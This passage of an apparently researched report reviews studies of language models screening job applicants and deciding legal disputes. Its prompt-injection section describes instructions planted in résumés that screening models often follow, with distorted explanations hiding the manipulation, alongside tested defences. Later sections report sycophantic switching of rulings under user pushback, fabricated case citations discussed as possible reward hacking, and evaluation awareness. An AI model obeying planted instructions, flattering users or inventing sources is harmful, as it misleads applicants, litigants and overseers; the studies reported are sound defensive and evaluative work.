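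To test the effect of alignment training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives the models associated with African Americans scored 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5 when the question named the group. When only dialect indicated race, the scores were −1.15 and −1.03, and the difference was not statistically significant.

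Their explanation is that people recognise open racism, so developers filter it out of the training text and raters mark it down. Few people recognise prejudice against a dialect, and the common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects alike. The scoring programs used in post-training may add to the problem, as *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that they often mark down text in African American English. The explanation is plausible, but the before-and-after comparison used only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

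*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three post-trained models from 2024 on the same 2,019 pairs: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, and they rated the standard version more favorably on almost all of them. For articulateness, the average difference was 0.59 to 0.69 times the standard deviation of the differences, a moderate effect.

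When the models saw both versions side by side, most gaps grew. DeepSeek-V3's grew by about half on average, but other Llama models showed weaker effects in this format. Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions the same score, which narrowed the gap for some traits but widened it for others.

Prejudice against the dialect therefore persisted after GPT-4, but the published replications appear to stop with models from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the models employers use now. Kondapally and colleagues also asked about tweets rather than applicants. Few people write a résumé in dialect, so the risk is probably greater where a screener reads social-media posts, as Hofmann and colleagues worry, or transcripts of spoken interviews.

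### Preference for model-written applications

Many applicants now use a chatbot to write or polish their applications, and an employer may use the same chatbot to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives those applicants an advantage. They started with 2,245 résumés written before chatbots were common. They say real job seekers wrote these résumés, although Keita and colleagues, who used the same public collection, treat them only as realistic stand-ins.

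Xu and colleagues removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one from the work history, education and skills. The evaluating model then saw only the two summaries, in random order, and picked the stronger one. Both described the same person, so differences in qualifications could not explain the choice.

A model might still prefer its own summary because it was better written. To allow for this, the researchers controlled for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. They then calculated

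gap = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

where β measures how much more likely the model is to choose a summary because it wrote it. The left-hand fraction is the probability that it picks its own version and the other is the probability that it picks the human one. For the five larger models, the gap ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points. Later papers sometimes quote these figures as the share of choices that went to the model's own text, but that share is higher. A gap of 82 points means that GPT-4o picked its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

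The researchers call this self-preference, but most of it may be a preference for machine-written text in general. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, they favoured their own much less strongly and less consistently. With the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 15.5 points, Llama-3.3-70B showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these preferences between models was significant when human judgments of quality replaced the statistical controls.

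To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues had a model shortlist four of ten résumés, five with human-written summaries and five with summaries the model had written itself. They report that the résumés with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. The size of this advantage is unclear because elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for a difference in percentage points. At 60%, these résumés would take about 2.5 of the four places instead of two if the figure is a relative increase, and more than three if it is a difference in percentage points.

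Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text cut the gap from 79 to 30 points for Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut GPT-4o's gap to 30. Two coin tosses in place of the small models would have cut it to 41, so the vote may simply have made the choice more random. The researchers did not check whether the vote still picked the better summary.

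Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied what happens when every applicant uses a model. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for 500 pairings of a real CV with a real job description, and nine of them scored the letters from 1 to 10. No candidate had applied for the job they were paired with. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the average advantage ranged from +0.45 points for letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash to −0.53 for letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12. Some preference for a model's own letters remained, at 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none.

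Even small differences can matter near a cutoff. Pagan and colleagues ranked 50 candidates for each job by CV, then gave the top 25 candidates letters written by one model and the bottom 25 candidates letters written by another. In the worst combination, 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their place because of the mismatch. About two more would have lost theirs anyway, because adding letters reshuffles candidates with similar scores even when everyone uses the same model.

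The evaluators preferred some models' letters mainly because those letters more often stayed close to the wording of the job advertisement and were easy to read, rather than because of self-recognition. Pagan and colleagues argue that the effect penalises poorer applicants, who can't pay for the better models. This is doubtful, since ChatGPT and Gemini have free versions and few job seekers run a model on their own laptop.

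Applicants who write without help are probably worse off than any of these. Pagan's experiment included no human-written letters, and the models in Xu's study are two generations old, so the size of the disadvantage today is unknown.

### Instructions hidden in applications

A language model receives its instructions and the résumé as one stream of text, so if the résumé contains an instruction to the screener, the model may follow it as though it came from the employer. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

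In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested whether screening systems were ready for use by running four open models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) on synthetic résumés for 14 jobs in India. Without protection, three of the four often followed instructions that the researchers had planted in a résumé.

Roy and colleagues tested defences that tell the model to treat the résumé as evidence, not as instructions, and mark where the applicant's text begins and ends or which words belong to it. A warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B in the test. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro became much more resistant when the system also marked the applicant's words, but Nemotron-3-Ultra still complied with the hidden instructions. Roy and colleagues summarise the improvement as a fall in compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but that can't describe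 all four models under the same defence.

Employees can also misuse a screening model. When a user without the authority to waive requirements asked the model to waive one and shortlist a candidate, it complied 65% of the time. Stating in the prompt who was allowed to make such changes reduced the rate to 6%, and marking the user's text reduced it further.

In all 93 of the audit's attacks that successfully manipulated the model's decision, its explanation also developed a new fault, such as listing a missing qualification as present. A recruiter could find nothing wrong by reading the explanation alone, but would have a good chance of noticing the fault by checking the explanation against the résumé.

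The audit covered a fixed set of attacks, and applicants could try others. It tested models with researcher-written prompts and did not test commercial hiring products, which may have extra filters. It also did not examine how many real applicants plant instructions or how often they succeed.

### Choosing the better-qualified applicant

A screener can treat every group equally and still choose badly, so fairness is different from validity. A screener is valid if it responds to qualifications that matter for the job and to nothing else.

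Validity is hard to test because there is seldom an agreed right answer. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by creating pairs in which one applicant had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more. They collected 186 job descriptions, used models to write a résumé that met each job's requirements, and then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. The screener could choose either applicant or call them equal.

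For five of the nine models, the table shows the share of pairs in which each model chose the better-qualified applicant. A range means the score varied depending on which model wrote the résumés. The columns for software jobs average over all three sizes of difference. The real résumés came from a Reddit forum.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Software jobs, synthetic résumés | Software jobs, real résumés |
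|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 94% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 80% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 72% | 43% |

The lowest scores look worse than they are. On the real résumés, Llama 3.3 70B called the applicants equal in the other 57% of pairs and almost never chose the weaker one. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the weaker applicant more often. Calling unequal applicants equal is a safer mistake than choosing the weaker one if a person then looks at both applications, but a tool that must produce a ranking has to break the tie somehow.

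When the models had to choose between equally qualified applicants, they tended to pick White men least often, though GPT-5 was close to even. Some of the reasons they gave were untrue, such as better formatting when the formatting was much the same.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, but Roy's audit found related problems in newer ones. Its 210 résumés followed the same method, and 15 experts checked samples of them. When checking requirements one by one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the missing ones, and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. For a software job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time.

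The audit also found a large order effect. All four models were more likely to choose the stronger of two résumés when it came second. When the stronger résumé came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time. Vohra and Ravikiran had found the opposite, a small advantage for the application listed first, so an employer can't correct for order without testing the particular model and prompt.

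Both studies define "better qualified" as having extra items on a list. Recruiters more often have to choose between people with different strengths. Neither study tested that kind of choice or followed anyone into a job.

### AI interviews with real applicants

The largest experiment with real applicants produced results favourable to AI. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, and the agent was the firm's own product. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*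 (2026) reports that the direct comparison between AI and human interviews covered 53,660 applications.

Among all applicants, the AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17% compared with human interviews, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse. Job starts and the number still employed rose by almost the same proportion, so people hired after AI interviews stayed about as often as those hired after human interviews, and the figures don't show that each hire was better.

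Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* attributes the result to the agents' skill at drawing out information relevant to hiring. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants with a choice picked the AI, though applicants found it less natural. Technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters needed roughly twice as long to review them.

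This is much stronger evidence about hiring outcomes than any test on synthetic résumés. But the AI agent collected information and people made the decisions, so the result does not support letting a model rank or reject applicants. Thirty-day retention is also a short-term measure, and it doesn't show how well people did the job.

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two smaller experiments with real applicants for technical jobs, mostly junior ones. In one experiment, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether a recruiter saw the AI's report on each. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen from résumés alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs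 from about 1 to 34 points, so the benefit could be large or negligible.

The other experiment made the AI interview part of the application process for 34,493 people. Finalists from that process had a pass rate 20 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Two of the researchers work for the platform that sells the interviews. The study had no data on performance after hiring.

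An interview might help because it can catch claims to skills that candidates lack, which a model that ranks résumés cannot do. About 21% of those who completed the interview in the larger experiment had listed a required skill on their résumé in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert reviewed 60 recorded interviews and agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had any proficiency in a skill.

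The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and three-quarters of the people invited never completed it. Aka and colleagues think many of these people were less interested in finding a new job, because those who completed the interview, including those who failed, were more likely to report a new job on LinkedIn five months later. But they also cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues (2026) with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs, in which requiring a recorded interview for an AI to assess cut the number who continued by about 53%. The requirement discouraged women and the best-qualified applicants most.

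## Experiments in which models decide court cases

Legal researchers have tested models on invented disputes in which the law favours one side, adding details that should make no difference, much as the résumé tests used files written to make one applicant clearly better. Others have used real appeals on which the judges disagreed. The best recent models decide one of the invented disputes perfectly, but a model's answer on the real appeals can change if the test is repeated, a better advocate argues the case or the arguments come in a different order.

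### A car accident and two states' laws

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case file that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 American federal judges. In the case, a woman is severely injured as a passenger in her friend's car, and a court has already assessed her damages for pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law, as the file describes it, caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

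Klerman and Spamann varied three things, each in two ways, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the file:

- The court sits in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court chooses whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived at the time.
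- The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
- Either the passenger or the driver is the more sympathetic person, through details such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs.

In the version with a South Dakota court, an accident in Kansas and a sympathetic driver, Nebraska law applies because both people lived in Nebraska. The driver owes the full $750,000, about half of it out of his own pocket. Sympathy for him would favour applying Kansas law, which caps the award. His later move to South Dakota doesn't matter, because only their homes at the time of the accident count. If a Wyoming court heard the same case, Kansas law would apply and the award would fall to $250,000.

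GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and reached the correct result in all 200 decisions. The judges did so in 32 of 61, or 52%. They did better under Wyoming's rule (10 of 13) than under South Dakota's standard (22 of 48), though 13 judges are too few to support a firm conclusion. The judges had 50 minutes and no law clerks.

The 200 decisions are repeated runs of one model on one dispute, so the 100% shows how reliably GPT-5 solves this problem, not how accurate it is across the law. Posner and Saran checked whether it had memorised the published study. It couldn't name the source, and several times it confidently credited the law professor Cass Sunstein. Telling GPT-5 that it was in an experiment didn't change the results, but this doesn't rule out evaluation awareness, since it may have recognised the test without being told.

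The table gives the results for the other models they tried. "Reasoning" models work through a problem step by step before they answer.

| Decision-maker | Reasoning model | Followed the law | Rule or standard made a difference | Accident location made a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 100% | no | no |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 100% | no | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 92% | yes | no |
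| GPT-4o | no | 90% | yes | yes |
| o4-mini | yes | 79% | no | yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | yes | 75% | yes | yes |
| 61 federal judges | – | 52% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | no | 50% | no | yes |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 50% | yes | no |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% by following South Dakota's standard every time and Wyoming's rule never, a pattern that guessing would be unlikely to produce. It seems to have applied the law of the shared home state regardless of the instructions in the file. Posner and Saran see a clear hierarchy with the most advanced models at the top. The order is less clear lower down, where GPT-4o beat two reasoning models and did far better than the newer GPT-4.1.

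Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on any of the models. (Dialect did shift older models' sentences in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, but those models had no case file to work from.)

### A war-crimes appeal

An earlier experiment, reported in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), gave a messier result. It had GPT-4o decide an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 federal judges and later to 91 law students. The appeal is based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appellant is a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. He argues that the prosecution had to prove his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes.

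Half the participants received a real precedent that rejected this argument, and half received one that accepted it. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or ridiculed the tribunal. The percentages below come from the differences and regression results in the paper.

| Share of convictions upheld | GPT-4o | Law students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
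| Precedent supports the conviction | 98% | 92% | 65% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 76% | 60% | 86% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 77% | 56% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 77% | 93% |

GPT-4o and the students responded to precedent and hardly at all to the defendant's character, while the judges did the opposite. The judges upheld more convictions when precedent pointed to reversal, though with only 31 judges this may be chance. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal materials whatever the result. The label is generous, because GPT-4o upheld three-quarters of the convictions when precedent pointed to reversal. Those decisions weren't errors, since the precedent was persuasive and not binding, but the model seems to have leaned towards upholding.

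The researchers also tried to prompt GPT-4o to be less formalist. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed it. When they told it to decide like a legal realist, who considers fairness and policy as well as doctrine, it upheld the conviction every time and cited policy to justify doing so. Sympathy affected its answers only when they asked it to act as a legal scholar assessing the trial court, and as the paper words it, the effect was in the opposite direction from the effect on judges.

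Of six other models, only GPT-4.1 came closer to the judges than to the students. Gemini 3 Pro was far from both groups, with rates that differed from the students' by 33 points on average and from the judges' by about 60.

### Is a departure from doctrine a mistake?

Klerman and Spamann counted every departure from doctrine in the car-accident case as an error. Posner and Saran count the same way but doubt that every departure is an error. Under South Dakota's standard, judges consider where the injury happened, where the conduct happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. A judge who gives most weight to the place of the accident may be using the discretion the standard allows.

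Of the judges' 29 departures, 26 came under that standard. If all 26 were legitimate, the judges followed the law in 58 of 61 cases (95%), and GPT-5's lead nearly disappears.

The judges' written reasons are evidence against such a charitable reading. In 14 of the 26, the judge used the driver's new address and so wrote that the two people lived in different states. This is a plain legal mistake, which GPT-4o also made in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. If those 14 decisions and the three Wyoming departures count as errors, the judges were right in 44 of 61, or 72%. That figure is still rough, because a judge who got the address wrong might have reached the same result for better reasons.

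Some judges may also have been avoiding the cap. The judges applied Nebraska law in 69% of cases, when doctrine called for it in 54%. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but two of the three judges who departed from Wyoming's rule did so to escape the cap, and both cited an exception for public policy. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, including Kansas's in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. A realist would say that these two judges saw an injustice and used the discretion the law gave them. A formalist could answer that a cap should be struck down openly, by a court with the power to do so, and that a trial judge shouldn't avoid it by choosing another state's law.

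The war-crimes results are the better argument for formalism. A defendant's likeability has little to do with whether he aided a crime, although Posner and Saran allow that remorse could bear on what he intended. They also discuss a study of bail in New York, where judges were legally allowed to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical program that predicted this risk could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime, partly because judges were weighing factors the law excluded. The program wasn't a language model, and few legal questions can be answered with a single number.

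Posner and Saran disagree, arguing that if following precedent made GPT-4o the better judge, law students would be better judges than professionals. They call this point decisive, but it isn't quite, because students could be better at applying one precedent to one case file and worse at most of what judges do. Their more serious worry is that a judge who never departs from a rule will apply it even where the result is absurd, when departing from rules is part of how the law adapts and keeps public support. But this defends only departures made for good reasons, and the experiment can't show whether the 31 judges were exercising good judgment or favouritism, because none of them mentioned sympathy in their explanations.

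### Asking the same question twenty times

The disputes Posner and Saran used had a known answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, reasoning that a case that splits a panel is hard. A model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three models each question 20 times in identical words, at the settings that should make the output as repeatable as possible.

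They define stability as the share of runs that give the more common answer. If party 1 wins 6 times and party 2 wins 14 times, stability is 14/20 = 70%. A question counts as unstable if even one run differs from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was unstable on 28% of the 50 questions they tried it on, but it doesn't allow the settings meant to make answers repeatable.

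The true figures are probably higher. If a model has a 5% chance of giving the less common answer on each run, all 20 runs will still agree 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and the question will count as stable.

One possible cause is rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and busy servers don't always add in the same order. When two next words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its analysis builds on that word.

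A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite sides and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had only weighed the interests differently. A lawyer who asked once would therefore get a competent opinion, with no hint that asking again might produce an equally competent one for the other side. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to a Virginia judge who settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin and was removed from the bench by the state's supreme court.

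The comparison is slightly unfair to Claude 3.5, which gave the same answer every time on nearly nine in ten questions. But the more consistent models didn't match the courts' decisions much more often. The models agreed with the actual outcome between 46% and 54% of the time, and with each other between 70% and 79%. They may have agreed with each other more often because the summaries favoured one side on some questions, or because similar training gave them similar habits.

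### How much a better advocate matters

In real courts, one side usually has the better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much this affects a model's decision. The study used 15 split appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments, covering both sides of every case. Twenty judge configurations, made up of large and small models with more or less reasoning, made about 24,000 decisions. For each decision, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates.

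Each advocate argued for either side at random, so before a judge whom the arguments never moved, each would win about half the time. Persuadability is the distance from that half:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of contests each advocate won, and n is the total number of contests. If one advocate wins 75 of 100, p = (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25. The value of p ranges from 0, where the choice of advocate makes no difference, to 0.5, where the same advocate always wins.

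Every configuration was persuadable. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time on average across all pairings, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and 91% of the time.

The table shows seven of the twenty judges. For the last column, each judge first decided the case without any arguments and then, in a fresh session, saw one argument for the other side. Gemini 3 Pro was withdrawn during the study, so its last two figures come from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

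| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins, most lopsided pairing | Decision changed when the order was reversed | Decision changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 85% | 27% | 82% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
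| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Low persuadability can mean that a judge has a settled position or that it can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano has the lowest figure in the first column, but it changed its decision after 82% of one-sided arguments, and reversing the order changed its decision more often than deciding at random would. The three large models at the top of the table rarely changed their decisions after a single argument, so they seem to have settled positions.

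Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched its decision 55% of the time when the opposing argument came as a user's reply in conversation, compared with 11% outside a conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in only about a tenth of these exchanges. A law clerk who argues with a chatbot's draft ruling may therefore change the model's decision for reasons unrelated to the law.

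Judges should be somewhat persuadable, because the right to a hearing is worth little if no argument can change the judge's mind. Nobody has run this test on experienced human judges, so it is unknown whether 72% is worse than what litigants already face. Even if it isn't, anyone who can't afford the better advocate would be at a disadvantage.

### Which side goes first

Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of decisions. Three of the twenty configurations consistently favored the side presented first, and five consistently favored the side presented second. In the other twelve, the changes roughly cancelled out, as they did for some models in the name audits.

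Suttle and Lillis conclude that the effect of order goes well beyond ordinary instability, because most models were more consistent than this when they decided the same cases without arguments. The comparison supports this conclusion less well for the steadiest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs at that rate can disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 15% of cases, so its 11% could be ordinary variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which allows for disagreement in at most about 6% of cases, so its 18% is much harder to explain without an order effect.

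### Legal content or rhetoric

It would be less worrying if the better advocates won by making better legal points. Suttle and Lillis looked for evidence of this in several ways and found some, but none of it was strong.

The researchers gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. If weak advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should narrow the gap between them and stronger advocates. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. When a model with the summary argued against the same model without it, the one with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, by margins from 51% to 68%. The judges probably saw the same arguments, which would make these eight wins weaker evidence than eight independent results.

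In 34 of 40 comparisons, models were also less persuadable in Irish cases than in American ones. Models know less Irish law, so this would make sense if they respond to legal substance but recognise it less easily in Irish cases. Persuadability varied significantly between countries in only 13 of the 40 set-ups.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the model judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, where the model judges consistently put it. The model judges were apparently responding to something the graduates didn't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, hardly better than chance, so their preferences are a weak standard for assessing the model judges.

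### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Some judges have given models the narrower task of interpreting a word. American courts often read a contract or statute according to its ordinary meaning, as a typical English speaker would understand it. In a dispute over whether insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of a trampoline, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots what the word ordinarily means. He reasoned that models can predict how people use words because they train on so much everyday writing.

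Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, object that small changes to a question can change a model's answer. Choi tested this in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* with 2,000 rewordings of each of five interpretive questions. The study found that answers depended heavily on the wording and that models often disagreed with one another. Someone who wants a particular answer could keep rephrasing the question until a model gives it.

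*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this kind, gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes that ordinary Americans had already judged. Each model saw each dispute in nine wordings, some of which only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes". Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer in every wording.

That number overstates the problem. One wording asks whether the model disagrees that the customer is not covered, which confuses people too, and the researchers deliberately chose mostly models with little post-training. GPT-4, the most developed of the 15 models, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. At best, its answers predicted the majority human view 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one dispute, paint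 leaks from a cracked bathtub and the policy covers escaping water. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying, but only 17% of people agreed.

Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein (2026) also conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. But most of the wording experiments with published numbers predate the current generation of models. In the one recent check, GPT-5 still got every decision right after Posner and Saran rewrote its instructions for the car-accident case. They tried only one rewrite, on a question with a fairly clear answer.

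### Case difficulty and model generation

The perfect scores come from newer models deciding a dispute with a set answer, while the worst instability comes from 2024 models deciding appeals that divided judges. The difference could be due to the difficulty of the question or the age of the model.

GPT-4o took both tests, which helps isolate the effect of difficulty. In the car-accident case, it made no errors under Wyoming's rule. Under South Dakota's standard it made 21, all in the 50 runs (25 for each of two versions) where the standard called for the cap. On the split appeals, it was unstable on 43% of questions. GPT-4o was therefore dependable where the law gave a clear instruction but erratic where it had to weigh different considerations.

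Newer models have improved on both kinds of question, though only the improvement on clear ones is well measured. GPT-5 got all 50 of those South Dakota decisions right. On split appeals, the large models in Suttle and Lillis's study gave their usual answer between 88% and 97% of the time when they saw no arguments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured stability differently, so these figures may overstate the improvement over GPT-4o. A model that gave a different answer once in every 20 tries on each question would score 95% in Suttle and Lillis's study but count as unstable on every question under Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's definition. No published study appears to have repeated Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test on a current model.

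Better models may never eliminate all variation on hard cases, because those cases have no agreed answer. Human judges also disagree, which is why these appeals were split. But anyone with a chatbot can repeat the question until they get the answer they prefer, while a litigant can't ask the same panel to vote again.

On this evidence, a model like GPT-5 would probably decide the dismissed warehouse worker's claim correctly every time if it depended on whether he had met a fixed filing deadline. But the claim would more likely depend on whether his employer dismissed him because of his complaint, and then the quality of the two briefs could determine the outcome.

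He would also need a model with knowledge of the law. Posner and Saran found all of GPT-5's explanations clear and accurate, but it had received every statute and case it needed and had to write only a paragraph. Models did much worse on the qualifying exam for Poland's public-procurement appeal chamber, which includes drafting a ruling. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), their answers averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners warned that the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

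## Measured rates of invented legal citations

The models in the court experiments mostly worked from files that contained the relevant law. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to draft a brief also relies on it to find the law, and the chatbot may cite a case that doesn't exist.

### How a model invents a case

American case citations follow a strict format. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 in a series of law reports, and the relevant passage is on page 767. The brackets give the court and the year. A model trained on many thousands of citations reproduces this format easily. A famous case's citation appears many times in the training text, so the most probable volume and page are usually the right ones. If the case is obscure, or no case on the point exists, some numbers are still more probable than others, and the model can produce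 those in a citation that looks the same as a correct one.

The model could answer that it knows of no such case, but training often rewards a guess. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) explains this argument, which Kalai and colleagues made in 2025. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.05, which is higher than the zero for "I don't know".

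Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether post-training makes models invent more citations. Twelve versions of three open models, from the base version to the finished one, answered 900 questions about American federal cases, medicine and other sciences. The questions had well-known sources, obscure ones or none. When the prompt was only the question, an estimated 34% of the post-trained versions' answers contained a fabricated citation. This rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations, and to 45% when it asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, so length explains only part of the increase to 74%.

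The base versions invented citations in fewer than 10% of answers, whether or not they were asked for citations, partly because they rarely cited anything. But when asked for citations, a fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, invented them about as often as the post-trained versions did.

Naboulsi suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a stand-in for the real goal, in this case by giving answers that look well sourced. The results are compatible with this but don't prove it. Most of the increase had already appeared after the first stage of post-training, before any rater compares answers, which suggests a simpler cause: the models may just have learned from the sample answers that good answers contain citations. The models were also small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial products.

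### Five kinds of citation error

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors they found in court filings into five types. They made up the examples of a wrong page and a misquote for a test, and the other examples come from real filings.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A man or woman suing without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case. |
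| Case name mismatch | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. |
| Incorrect page reference | The passage is on page 514, but the brief cites page 511. |
| Misquotation | The opinion has "falls within those carve-outs", but the brief has "resides within those exclusions". |
| Misrepresented content | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real case, for a rule about proving defamation that does not appear in the opinion. |

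Non-existent cases and mismatched names are fabricated citations. In the other three types, the case is real, so a reader has to open the opinion to find the problem. A wrong page number may waste ten minutes of a clerk's time, but a misrepresented case can change who wins the lawsuit.

### Eight versions of ChatGPT

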